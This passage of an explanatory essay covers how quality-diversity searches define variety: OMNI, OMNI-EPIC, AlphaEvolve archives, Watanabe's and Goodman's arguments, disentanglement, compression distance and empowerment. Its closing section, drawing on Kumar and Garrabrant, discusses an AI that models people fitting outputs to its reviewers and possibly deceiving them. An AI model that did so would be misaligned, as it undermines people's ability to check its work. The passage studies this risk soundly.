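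OMNI trains one agent on many tasks and has no behavior descriptor. It first favors tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, a sign that the agent is learning or forgetting them. It then gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model predicts which other tasks people would find interesting. If the model predicts that a task is boring, OMNI multiplies the chance of practicing it by 0.001.

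Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They counted 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which were versions of the interesting ones with larger quantities ("collect 7 wood"), and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. The table gives medians over ten runs.

| How the agent's tasks were selected | Interesting or boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
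|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgment of interest | 82 | 14 |

Removing the language model reduced the number of interesting tasks learned from 14 to 9. In a second game with 1,364 tasks, removing it reduced the number learned from 8 to 4. The agent also learned more tasks overall when the model steered it away from the boring ones, probably because an agent that can collect one piece of wood has already learned most of what it needs to collect seven.

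The researchers also replaced the language model with an oracle for which tasks were interesting, and the results hardly changed, so the model could apply their distinction almost perfectly. But they had decided that repetition was boring, and the prompt gave the model examples of choosing interesting tasks. They obtained similar gains when the boring tasks were instead combinations of existing tasks or existing tasks under other names. Most people would probably agree with all these judgments, so this was a fairly easy test. A harder test would include judgments on which people disagree, such as whether an agent that can build a table should next learn to decorate it.

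In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 generated the tasks as well. The agent learned 13 of them, compared with 2 when a program generated random tasks and selected among them by learning progress. Many random tasks were too difficult, so GPT-4's choice of tasks the agent could manage may explain as much of this gap as its choice of interesting ones.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea so that a language model also writes the code for each task's simulated world and reward. The system keeps an archive of tasks that grows without limit. To create a new task, it gives the model several similar ones from the archive and requests one that is learnable and interestingly different. In a second request, the model compares the new task with its closest neighbors in the archive, and the task is discarded if it adds nothing interesting. This check serves the same purpose as the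 distance threshold l in an unstructured archive, but nobody specifies a distance or a list of measurements.

The system started from three example tasks that had no moving objects and produced tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. In one run, a simulated wheeled robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only one. Most of the selection for interest therefore probably happened when the model proposed the tasks.

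Faldor and colleagues tested two reduced versions of the system, one without an archive and one that neither asked for interesting tasks nor checked for them afterwards. The full system produced significantly more varied tasks than either, over three runs per version. To measure variety, the researchers used another model to convert each task's description and code into an embedding, reduced the embeddings to two numbers, and counted the occupied cells of a 50-by-50 grid. The evaluation therefore used axes, although they were unnamed and the search did not use them.

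The full system also produced more tasks that were suitably difficult, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model rated as interesting. This result is less informative because only the full system had used a language model to select tasks for interestingness. Faldor and colleagues also asked 50 participants whether the robot had completed its task, and their answers matched the system's in 72.7% of cases. This study did not measure whether people found the tasks interesting.

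### Archives in program search

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the promising versions in a database. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

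In AlphaEvolve's overview diagram, a human is responsible for the "What?" and AlphaEvolve for the "How?" The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs each new program and returns one or more scores. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* also makes users responsible for designing the evaluator. Users can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, and add the grade to the scores or discard programs that fail. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as designed mainly for constructing objects with good numerical properties, on problems that users suggest. Users therefore set an explicit objective, and variety is a means of reaching it.

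How AlphaEvolve defines variety is less clear. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve's developers name MAP-Elites as an inspiration for the database but give no further details. OpenEvolve, an open-source system built on the same idea, does use a MAP-Elites grid, and researchers who build on it or design similar systems have described their axes:

- In *RankEvolve* (2026), a search for better document-retrieval algorithms, the axes are the length of the code and its edit distance from the other programs, which is roughly the number of characters one would have to change.
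- DeepEvolve, the system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), uses performance as well as complexity and diversity, with the last two again based on code length and edit distance. Its archive holds only ten programs by default.
- *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025), which uses OpenEvolve to look for one-to-one matchings between mathematical sets, describes the axes as user-defined and gives code complexity as an example.

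In these cases, the language model writes the programs, but people or the software's defaults set the axes and so determine which differences the archive preserves.

Length and edit distance are convenient because they work for any program, but they measure the text instead of what the program does. Renaming a variable that occurs 40 times changes at least 40 characters without changing the program's behavior. Changing "less than" to "greater than" can alter a single character and reverse every decision the program makes. The meaning of a position on the edit-distance axis also changes during the search, since a program that was unusual among the first 20 may be typical among the next 200.

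The grid's influence on the search also varies. *GAE* (2026) describes OpenEvolve as drawing each parent from its archive, and the search for bijections draws programs at random from the grid. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) instead describes OpenEvolve's grid as a source of extra example programs for the prompt, with no effect on which program becomes the parent. The descriptor can then influence the search only through how the language model uses those examples.

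AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve also divide their programs among "islands", separate populations that occasionally exchange their best members. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that this keeps the search from settling too early on one kind of solution. Islands preserve variety without a descriptor, because programs on different islands don't compete, however similar they are. But two islands can arrive at the same program, since nothing forces them to differ. People still set the number of islands and how often programs migrate.

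*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports an ablation of its archive that compares an ordinary grid, the cluster-based cells of CVT-MAP-Elites, and a simple list of the highest-scoring programs. MAP-Elites was necessary to surpass AlphaEvolve's results, and the cluster-based version had the best average score and needed the fewest attempts. This supports keeping a varied archive. But the comparison changed how the system divided the feature space, so it does not show whether different features would have done better or worse.

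An archive with varied code may also contain few different ideas. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve, on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. The most common kind of edit was adjusting numerical constants. Edits that changed the program's structure, improved its efficiency or brought in an external library were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier.

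The chain of parents from the starting program to the best one was also short, with a median of six steps in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Each run had 100 rounds, so most programs in a typical run were not ancestors of the best one. The results show that counting textual changes would overstate how many new ideas a run had tried. They can't show that axes based on code text caused the repetition, because Pelleriti and colleagues did not vary the archives.

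### Whose judgment the model supplies

Garrabé and colleagues present their method as a way to avoid expert work. A designer normally writes a success test, a fitness function and a descriptor for each new skill, usually by trial and error. The method used the same prompts for four tasks, with only the task description changed. This would save a lot of work for a user with a hundred tasks, even if somebody still has to check the results.

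Zhang and colleagues make nearly the opposite case for OMNI. They want human judgment in the system because they think formulas written without it reward trivial variety, and they use a language model because it has learned what people find interesting. The two accounts are compatible. The language model takes over the designer's work, which it can do because it has learned from a great deal of human writing which differences people tend to mention. The experiments are not evidence that it has found a standard of variety independent of people.

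Descriptor code and named axes are easier to inspect than a trained encoder's output. A language model's verdict that a task is "interestingly new" is harder to check, since the model could give a plausible reason for either answer.

The agreement rates from the story experiments are encouraging, but a search puts more pressure on a judge than a survey does. Two people who each make mistakes may partly correct each other. In a search, one model scores every candidate, so the same blind spot affects every cell, and the search keeps whatever exploits it. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several models in the hope that their blind spots differ. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop such problems once a system optimizes for it, and propose updating the model with new human feedback. (The next section takes up whether a system that looks for interesting things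 needs a model of people at all.)

Agreement on a named axis also doesn't show that the axis was worth having. When Bradley and colleagues varied whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many stories focused on the hero at the expense of the interaction between the two characters, which a writer would naturally care about. A search over genre would likewise not select for variety between first-person and third-person stories unless someone added that axis.

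They suggest asking a language model to propose axes during the search, and they tested part of this idea. A search began with either genre or ending as its only axis and gained the other halfway through. On the two-axis grid, it did much better than a search that kept one axis throughout, and nearly as well as one that used both from the start. An archive can therefore take on a new axis mid-run, but people had written both axes in advance.

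In the robot study, GPT-4o proposed the axes, and the researchers scored the results on descriptors that experts had chosen. As with AURORA, such scores can't show whether the search found a useful kind of variety that the experts had missed. They also don't show what the model would have left out without the hints in its prompt.

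## Whether a measure of difference can be free of human choices

Human choices shaped every descriptor described so far, including the learned ones. Results in logic and machine learning show that any measure of difference has to favor some features over others, so no future method will avoid choosing among features. But these results don't show that people have to make that choice. Natural evolution has produced an enormous variety of organisms without anyone deciding what should count as different.

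### Counting shared properties

Counting all the properties that two things share would avoid favoring any feature, but it wouldn't distinguish similar things from different ones. As Blumson explains in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that if every possible property counts, any two distinguishable things share the same number of properties. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, because by this count an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

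The four gaits from the earlier example show how the count works. Each gait either uses or spares a certain leg, and either keeps the body steady or lets it roll.

| Gait | Uses the leg | Is steady | Has the same answer in both columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | yes |

A and D differ in both of the first two properties, but they share the third, which follows from the other two. Combining properties with "and", "or" and "not" eventually gives a column for every possible pattern of yes and no in the four rows. There are 2⁴ = 16 such patterns, and every pair of gaits shares four of them:

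| Properties that A and B share | Properties that A and D share |
|---|---|
| Uses the leg | Has the same answer in both columns |
| Uses the leg or is steady | Spares the leg or is steady |
| Uses the leg or rolls | Uses the leg or rolls |
| Is one of the four gaits | Is one of the four gaits |

With n distinguishable things, a property that two of them share may or may not apply to each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. Another 2ⁿ⁻² apply to the first but not the second, and the same number apply to the second but not the first. Each pair therefore shares exactly a third of the properties that at least one of the two has.

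There is no logical reason to treat the third column differently from the first two, although it may look contrived. Someone who started with "uses the leg" and "has the same answer in both columns" could define "is steady" from those two. With this pair as the descriptor, A and D differ in one measurement and A and C differ in two. The original pair reverses these counts. Which gait is closer to A therefore depends on the descriptor, even though both descriptors contain the same information.

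In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and "grue", a property invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Like the third column, grue seems artificial only to someone who already takes other properties as basic.

### Goodman's objections to similarity

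Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, uses a version of the same count to argue that similarity means little until someone says in what respect two things are similar. Goodman adds that counting only important properties doesn't solve the problem, because importance is "a highly volatile matter" that changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a spectator may compare bags by shape and color, a pilot by weight and a passenger by destination, so each could group the same bags differently.

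Goodman says much the same about behavior. Someone who hits a tennis ball against a barn door twice has repeated the behavior, even if the arm moved differently each time. A person who has just swatted a fly and is told "Do that again" might ask whether to swat another fly or repeat the movement. In the robot-arm experiments, the designers faced the same question and chose to record where the ball stopped rather than how the arm moved.

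Comparing by only one measurement doesn't fully solve the problem. Musical pitch is a single number, the frequency of vibration, yet Goodman asks whether middle C is more like the C an octave above it or a note closer in frequency. A quality-diversity search for melodies with frequency as its axis would put the two Cs in distant cells, although many listeners would group them together.

Goodman compares similarity to motion, which also makes sense only relative to something. But he thinks similarity has a further problem, because once we specify how two things are similar, we no longer need the word "similar". Saying that two gaits are similar in using the left front leg means only that both use it. By the same reasoning, calling an archive "diverse in foot contact" means only that its gaits have many different patterns of foot contact, and calling it just "diverse" is incomplete because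 it doesn't specify how the gaits differ.

Some psychologists are less pessimistic. In *Respects for Similarity* (1993), Medin, Goldstone and Gentner argue that the process of comparing two things systematically determines which respects are relevant, so similarity may still help explain how people think. This would make human judgments of similarity more predictable, which helps anyone who trains an encoder on them, but the judgments would still depend on people.

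### Unequal weights

To escape the ugly duckling theorem, a measure has to leave out some properties or give them less weight. But a shorter list of properties can fail too. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed a list without negative or disjunctive ("or") properties. Blumson, building on an earlier criticism, shows that the rules for this list leave each thing with at most one property, so no two different things resemble each other at all.

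Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them, so that "is red" can count for more than "is red or square". His account works whether the weights reflect importance to people, as Goodman thought, or an objective "naturalness", as the philosopher David Lewis thought. Lewis's examples of natural properties include the charges and masses of particles, which do not depend on anyone's interests.

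The theorem therefore shows that a measure of difference needs unequal weights, but not where those weights must come from. Lewis's list from physics would not help much with gaits. Blumson cites the objection that everyday objects do not typically resemble each other in fundamental physical properties. The charges and masses of a robot's particles are the same whether it lurches or glides, so they give no reason to weight foot contact more heavily than body roll.

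### What an encoder can't learn from data alone

Many researchers have tried to train encoders to find the right features in unlabeled data. They assume that a few independent factors produce the data, such as the position of an object and the lighting in a picture, and they want a "disentangled" code, which has a separate number for each factor. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning such a code from unlabeled data is impossible in general without assumptions about both the model and the data.

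Let z be a list of d independent factors, with d at least 2, so that

p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d).

The theorem states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j.

Changing any one of the original factors therefore changes all of the new ones. Both sets of factors can produce the same data with the same probabilities, so an encoder can't identify the real set from the data alone.

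For example, suppose a robot's speed s and body tilt t are independent, follow bell curves, and are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Now define

u = (s + t)/√2 and v = (s − t)/√2.

The numbers u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curves, so a world whose basic factors are u and v would produce the same recordings as one whose basic factors are speed and tilt.

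Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods on seven sets of pictures with known factors, training more than 12,000 models. Settings and random starting conditions seemed to matter more than the choice of method. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that settings that had worked well on other data beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time. The researchers found no way to tell good models from bad ones without labels.

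For a learned descriptor, the theorem means that training on recordings alone can't guarantee one axis for speed and another for tilt. How much this matters depends partly on the archive. Suppose two gaits have the same speed, s = 1, and tilts of 0.2 and −0.2. On a grid with borders at zero, they fall into different cells if the axes are s and t. If the axes are u and v, the gaits are at about (0.85, 0.57) and (0.57, 0.85), so they share a cell and the archive discards one of them. An archive without a grid, such as AURORA's, could treat them the same way in both cases, because they are 0.4 apart either way. (Other functions covered by the theorem can also change distances.)

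The encoder can fail to separate the factors without losing information, since anyone who knows u and v can calculate s and t. The theorem doesn't imply that a descriptor has to separate the factors to be useful. Locatello and colleagues found no evidence in their experiments that better-separated codes made later tasks easier to learn.

They also point out that real data may have structure that suitable assumptions can exploit, so the task may still be possible in practice. Their theorem covers a learner that sees only samples of the data. A robot can get more information by moving one motor at a time and recording what changes. This information comes from the robot's own actions rather than from human labels, but whether it is enough to identify the factors depends on the robot and its surroundings.

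Watanabe's theorem does not settle whether some features are more basic than others. In the setting that Locatello and colleagues studied, the world has real factors, but they are hard to find. An assumption that helps find them might be a fact about physics, such as the fact that objects rarely jump from place to place, and need not concern what people want.

### Distance between parameters

Researchers have several candidates for a measure of difference that doesn't depend on anyone's view of what matters. The simplest is the distance between the solutions' parameters. But with this measure, as in the earlier test with all 36 numbers of a gait, solutions that behave identically can count as different. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that an agent can therefore be at a nonzero distance from itself.

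Neural networks with very different parameters can easily behave the same way. In a network with one hidden layer of ten units, reordering the units along with their connections does not affect what the network does. The units have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so a search for parameters that are far apart could fill an archive with copies of one behavior.

An engineer writes the encoding for a robot, whereas an organism's encoding is DNA, which nobody designed. Measuring difference by DNA removes the human choice but leaves the same problem, since some differences in DNA have no effect on the organism.

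### Compression-based distance

*Agent Spaces* also describes a measure that Gomez applied to recordings of what agents do. It uses the normalized compression distance, which treats two recordings as similar if knowing one helps to compress the other:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

Here C(x) is the length of recording x after compression, and C(xy) is the compressed length of the two recordings joined. If x compresses to 100 units, y to 120 and the two joined to 150, their distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. The distance is close to 0 for identical recordings and close to 1 for recordings with nothing in common.

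This measure can detect regularities that nobody thought to list, but it depends on what is recorded. Suppose two robots walk identically, and an ideal compressor reduces each recording to 100 units. Their distance is 0. Then an engineer adds a faulty sensor whose random readings add 1,000 incompressible units to each recording. Each recording now compresses to 1,100 units and the pair to 2,100, so the distance rises to 1,000/1,100, or about 0.91.

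A person or a further rule has to decide that the faulty sensor isn't part of the behavior. The choice of compressor matters too, because a regularity that the compressor can't use has no effect on the distance. In theory, the length of the shortest program that reproduces a recording could replace its compressed length. The choice of programming language would then change the lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount could be large relative to a short recording's length, and no general method can find the shortest program.

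Measures that don't rely on knowledge of the task can also make a search less effective, because the maze experiments showed that novelty search struggles with vast behavior spaces and irrelevant dimensions. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) addressed this by adding a fitness objective.

### Influence on the future

Another candidate depends on what an agent can control, so it can ignore the random sensor. Empowerment measures how much influence an agent's actions have on its future state:

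empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing actions.

I(A; S′), the mutual information between the action A and the later state S′, is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the robot's actions have fully predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach. A robot in an open area that can move one step in any of four directions has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so only three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to about 1.6 bits. A sensor with random readings adds nothing to empowerment in either place, because the robot can't influence it.

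Skill-discovery methods use a related quantity to produce varied behavior. The agent receives the number of a skill, z, and acts. A second network, q, then tries to guess the number from the state s that the agent reaches. The agent's reward is

log q(z | s) − log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill. The reward is high when the guess is confident and correct, so the agent learns skills that lead to recognizably different states. As *AutoQD* puts it, such methods typically train a fixed number of policies to be "maximally different or distinguishable".

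Mutual information also stays the same when the scale of a measurement changes, for example from x to x², so the choice of scale, which matters in MAP-Elites, does not matter here.

Mutual information measures whether two behaviors can be told apart, not how far apart they are. With ten equally likely skills, its maximum is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A robot reaches this maximum if each skill takes it to a different room. It also does so if the skills take it to ten points a millimetre apart, provided its position sensor is accurate enough. To favor the rooms, a designer has to add some measure of distance or limit the sensor's precision.

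The designer also sets the number of skills, how far ahead to look, and what the state includes. If the four-direction robot can also turn a lamp on or off with each move, its empowerment is 3 bits when the state includes the lamp and 2 bits when it doesn't. Evolution has determined an animal's senses and muscles, so they need not reflect human purposes. Engineers choose a robot's sensors and motors, but usually not with empowerment in mind.

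*Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) describes a method that rewards robots for accurately predicting their own sensor readings. In its experiments, this produced a variety of behaviors competitive with novelty search. The method didn't need a descriptor to produce this variety, but the robots' sensors still determined what there was to predict.

### Natural evolution

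Natural evolution has no written descriptor, encoder or prediction reward. Organisms compete when they need the same food, light or space, and a slower runner can survive by eating something the fastest runner doesn't eat. In MAP-Elites terms, the two occupy different cells, but the available food and the other organisms present determine the boundary between those cells. New organisms, such as the beavers mentioned earlier, can also create niches for others.

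Biologists need a measure of difference to describe this variety. Blumson quotes a book on biodiversity that calls classifying organisms by overall similarity "hopeless". According to the book, a horse fly, a fruit fly and a bee are all equally alike if every characteristic counts. But evolution works without such a classification, since two insects compete for a flower whether or not anyone has decided how similar they are.

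Evolution is the strongest counterexample to the claim that variety requires a human purpose. It is hard to copy in a computer because someone has to write the physics of the simulated world and decide what its organisms can eat. Those decisions could affect the results as much as a descriptor would, even if the programmer has no particular organisms in mind. Evolution also doesn't tend to produce what people want, and it has produced parasites as well as crops.

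| Candidate | What fixes the variables | Must a human purpose fix them? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between parameters | The encoding | No, as DNA shows, but people write the encodings of robot controllers |
| Compression-based distance | The recording and the compressor | No, but in an artificial system people usually choose both |
| Influence on the future | The body, the senses and how far ahead to look | No, since evolution has determined the bodies and senses of animals |
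| Natural evolution | Physics, resources and other organisms | No |

### Assumptions without human purposes

One way to test whether a measure of difference contains human choices is to ask whether the results would change if the designer wanted something else. This is more informative about descriptors than asking whether a person built the system, which is true of every artificial system. A designer who wants a robot to survive a broken leg might choose foot contact as the descriptor, while one who wants it to carry a full glass might choose body roll, and their archives would differ. But if both use empowerment on the same robot, with the same sensors and time horizon, they get the same result whatever their goals.

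A scientific theory can also determine which differences matter. Goodman writes that whether two experiments count as the same depends on a theory. He treats ordinary actions separately, since how we classify them depends on people's purposes. For a simple gas, pressure, volume and temperature predict a great deal, while the color of the container predicts almost nothing. An AI that studied gases could learn to ignore the container's color without knowing which colors people prefer.

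An AI that uses prediction to measure difference still needs to know what to predict. A container's color, for example, would matter a great deal in a study of how containers heat up in sunlight. The AI could choose its own targets by a rule that doesn't mention people, such as looking for whatever it can learn to predict or control. But it might then spend its time on regularities that nobody finds useful. OMNI adds a language model's judgment of interestingness to address this problem.

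### A designer's purpose and a model of people

Human purposes in the descriptor are not necessarily a problem if the aim is to build an AI that does science without modeling people. A chemist who wants a varied archive of materials might choose density and melting point as the axes. That choice reflects the chemist's interests, but the system receives only two physical measurements and learns almost nothing about chemists. OMNI's judge of interestingness, by contrast, is useful because it has learned to predict what people find interesting.

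Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant explain why this difference might matter in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They argue that researchers working on the safety of advanced AI should put more effort into approaches that work without human models, which include models of what people prefer or approve of and models that imitate other parts of human thinking.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that people can check an AI's results more reliably if the AI has no model of people. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people review the design. If the AI has no model of people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, the design may look good partly because the AI fitted it to the reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes a high score weaker evidence of knowledge.

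Likewise, if a search fills an archive of scientific results with experiments that a model predicts people will find interesting, a scientist's excitement about them is weaker evidence that they are important. The search for stories had a similar problem when it found texts that a language model rated highly but people did not.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation, because a system that can predict people's mistakes and reactions can deceive them more easily. This concern is much more serious for a capable agent that acts in the world than for a program that fills a grid with gaits.

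Methods for defining difference vary in how much they model people:

| Source of the descriptor or judgment | Where human purposes enter | Model of people |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | Choice of measurements | None |
| Encoder trained on sensor data | Choice of sensors and training method | None |
| Encoder trained on human comparisons | Choice of examples, and the answers | A narrow one, of which solutions look alike |
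| Code that a language model writes before the search | Task description and training text | Used to write the code, but not to judge candidates |
| Language model that judges interestingness | Prompt and training text | Used throughout the search |

The effect of a model of people depends on when the system uses it. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even without a human model, people reject outputs they dislike and revise the system, which gradually favors outputs that fool people. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than optimizing for approval inside the system, because it acts less often. A researcher who changes the axes after seeing a dull archive applies this weaker pressure, while a language model that scores every candidate for interest applies the stronger kind.

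An axis in physical units can still contain information about people. Sound engineers often measure loudness in decibels adjusted for the sensitivity of human hearing, so an axis in those units contains a simple model of the ear. Kumar and Garrabrant make the broader point that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it. The amount varies greatly, though, and a melting point contains far less information about people than a prediction of what will impress them.

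Human influence can also enter through other parts of the system. In AlphaEvolve and similar systems, a language model trained on human writing proposes the programs, so using code length as an axis doesn't remove what that model has learned about people. A search that varies numbers at random and tests the results in a physics simulator comes much closer to having no model of people.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system without human models is harder to make useful, because written specifications usually omit things that people care about. Without information about people, a search for varied molecules would have no basis for excluding poisons and could fill some of its cells with them. The chemist could penalize toxicity in the fitness function, but would have to think of it first. Supervising how a system reasons, as well as checking its results, might catch some of these omissions,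 but it would also give the system information about its supervisors.
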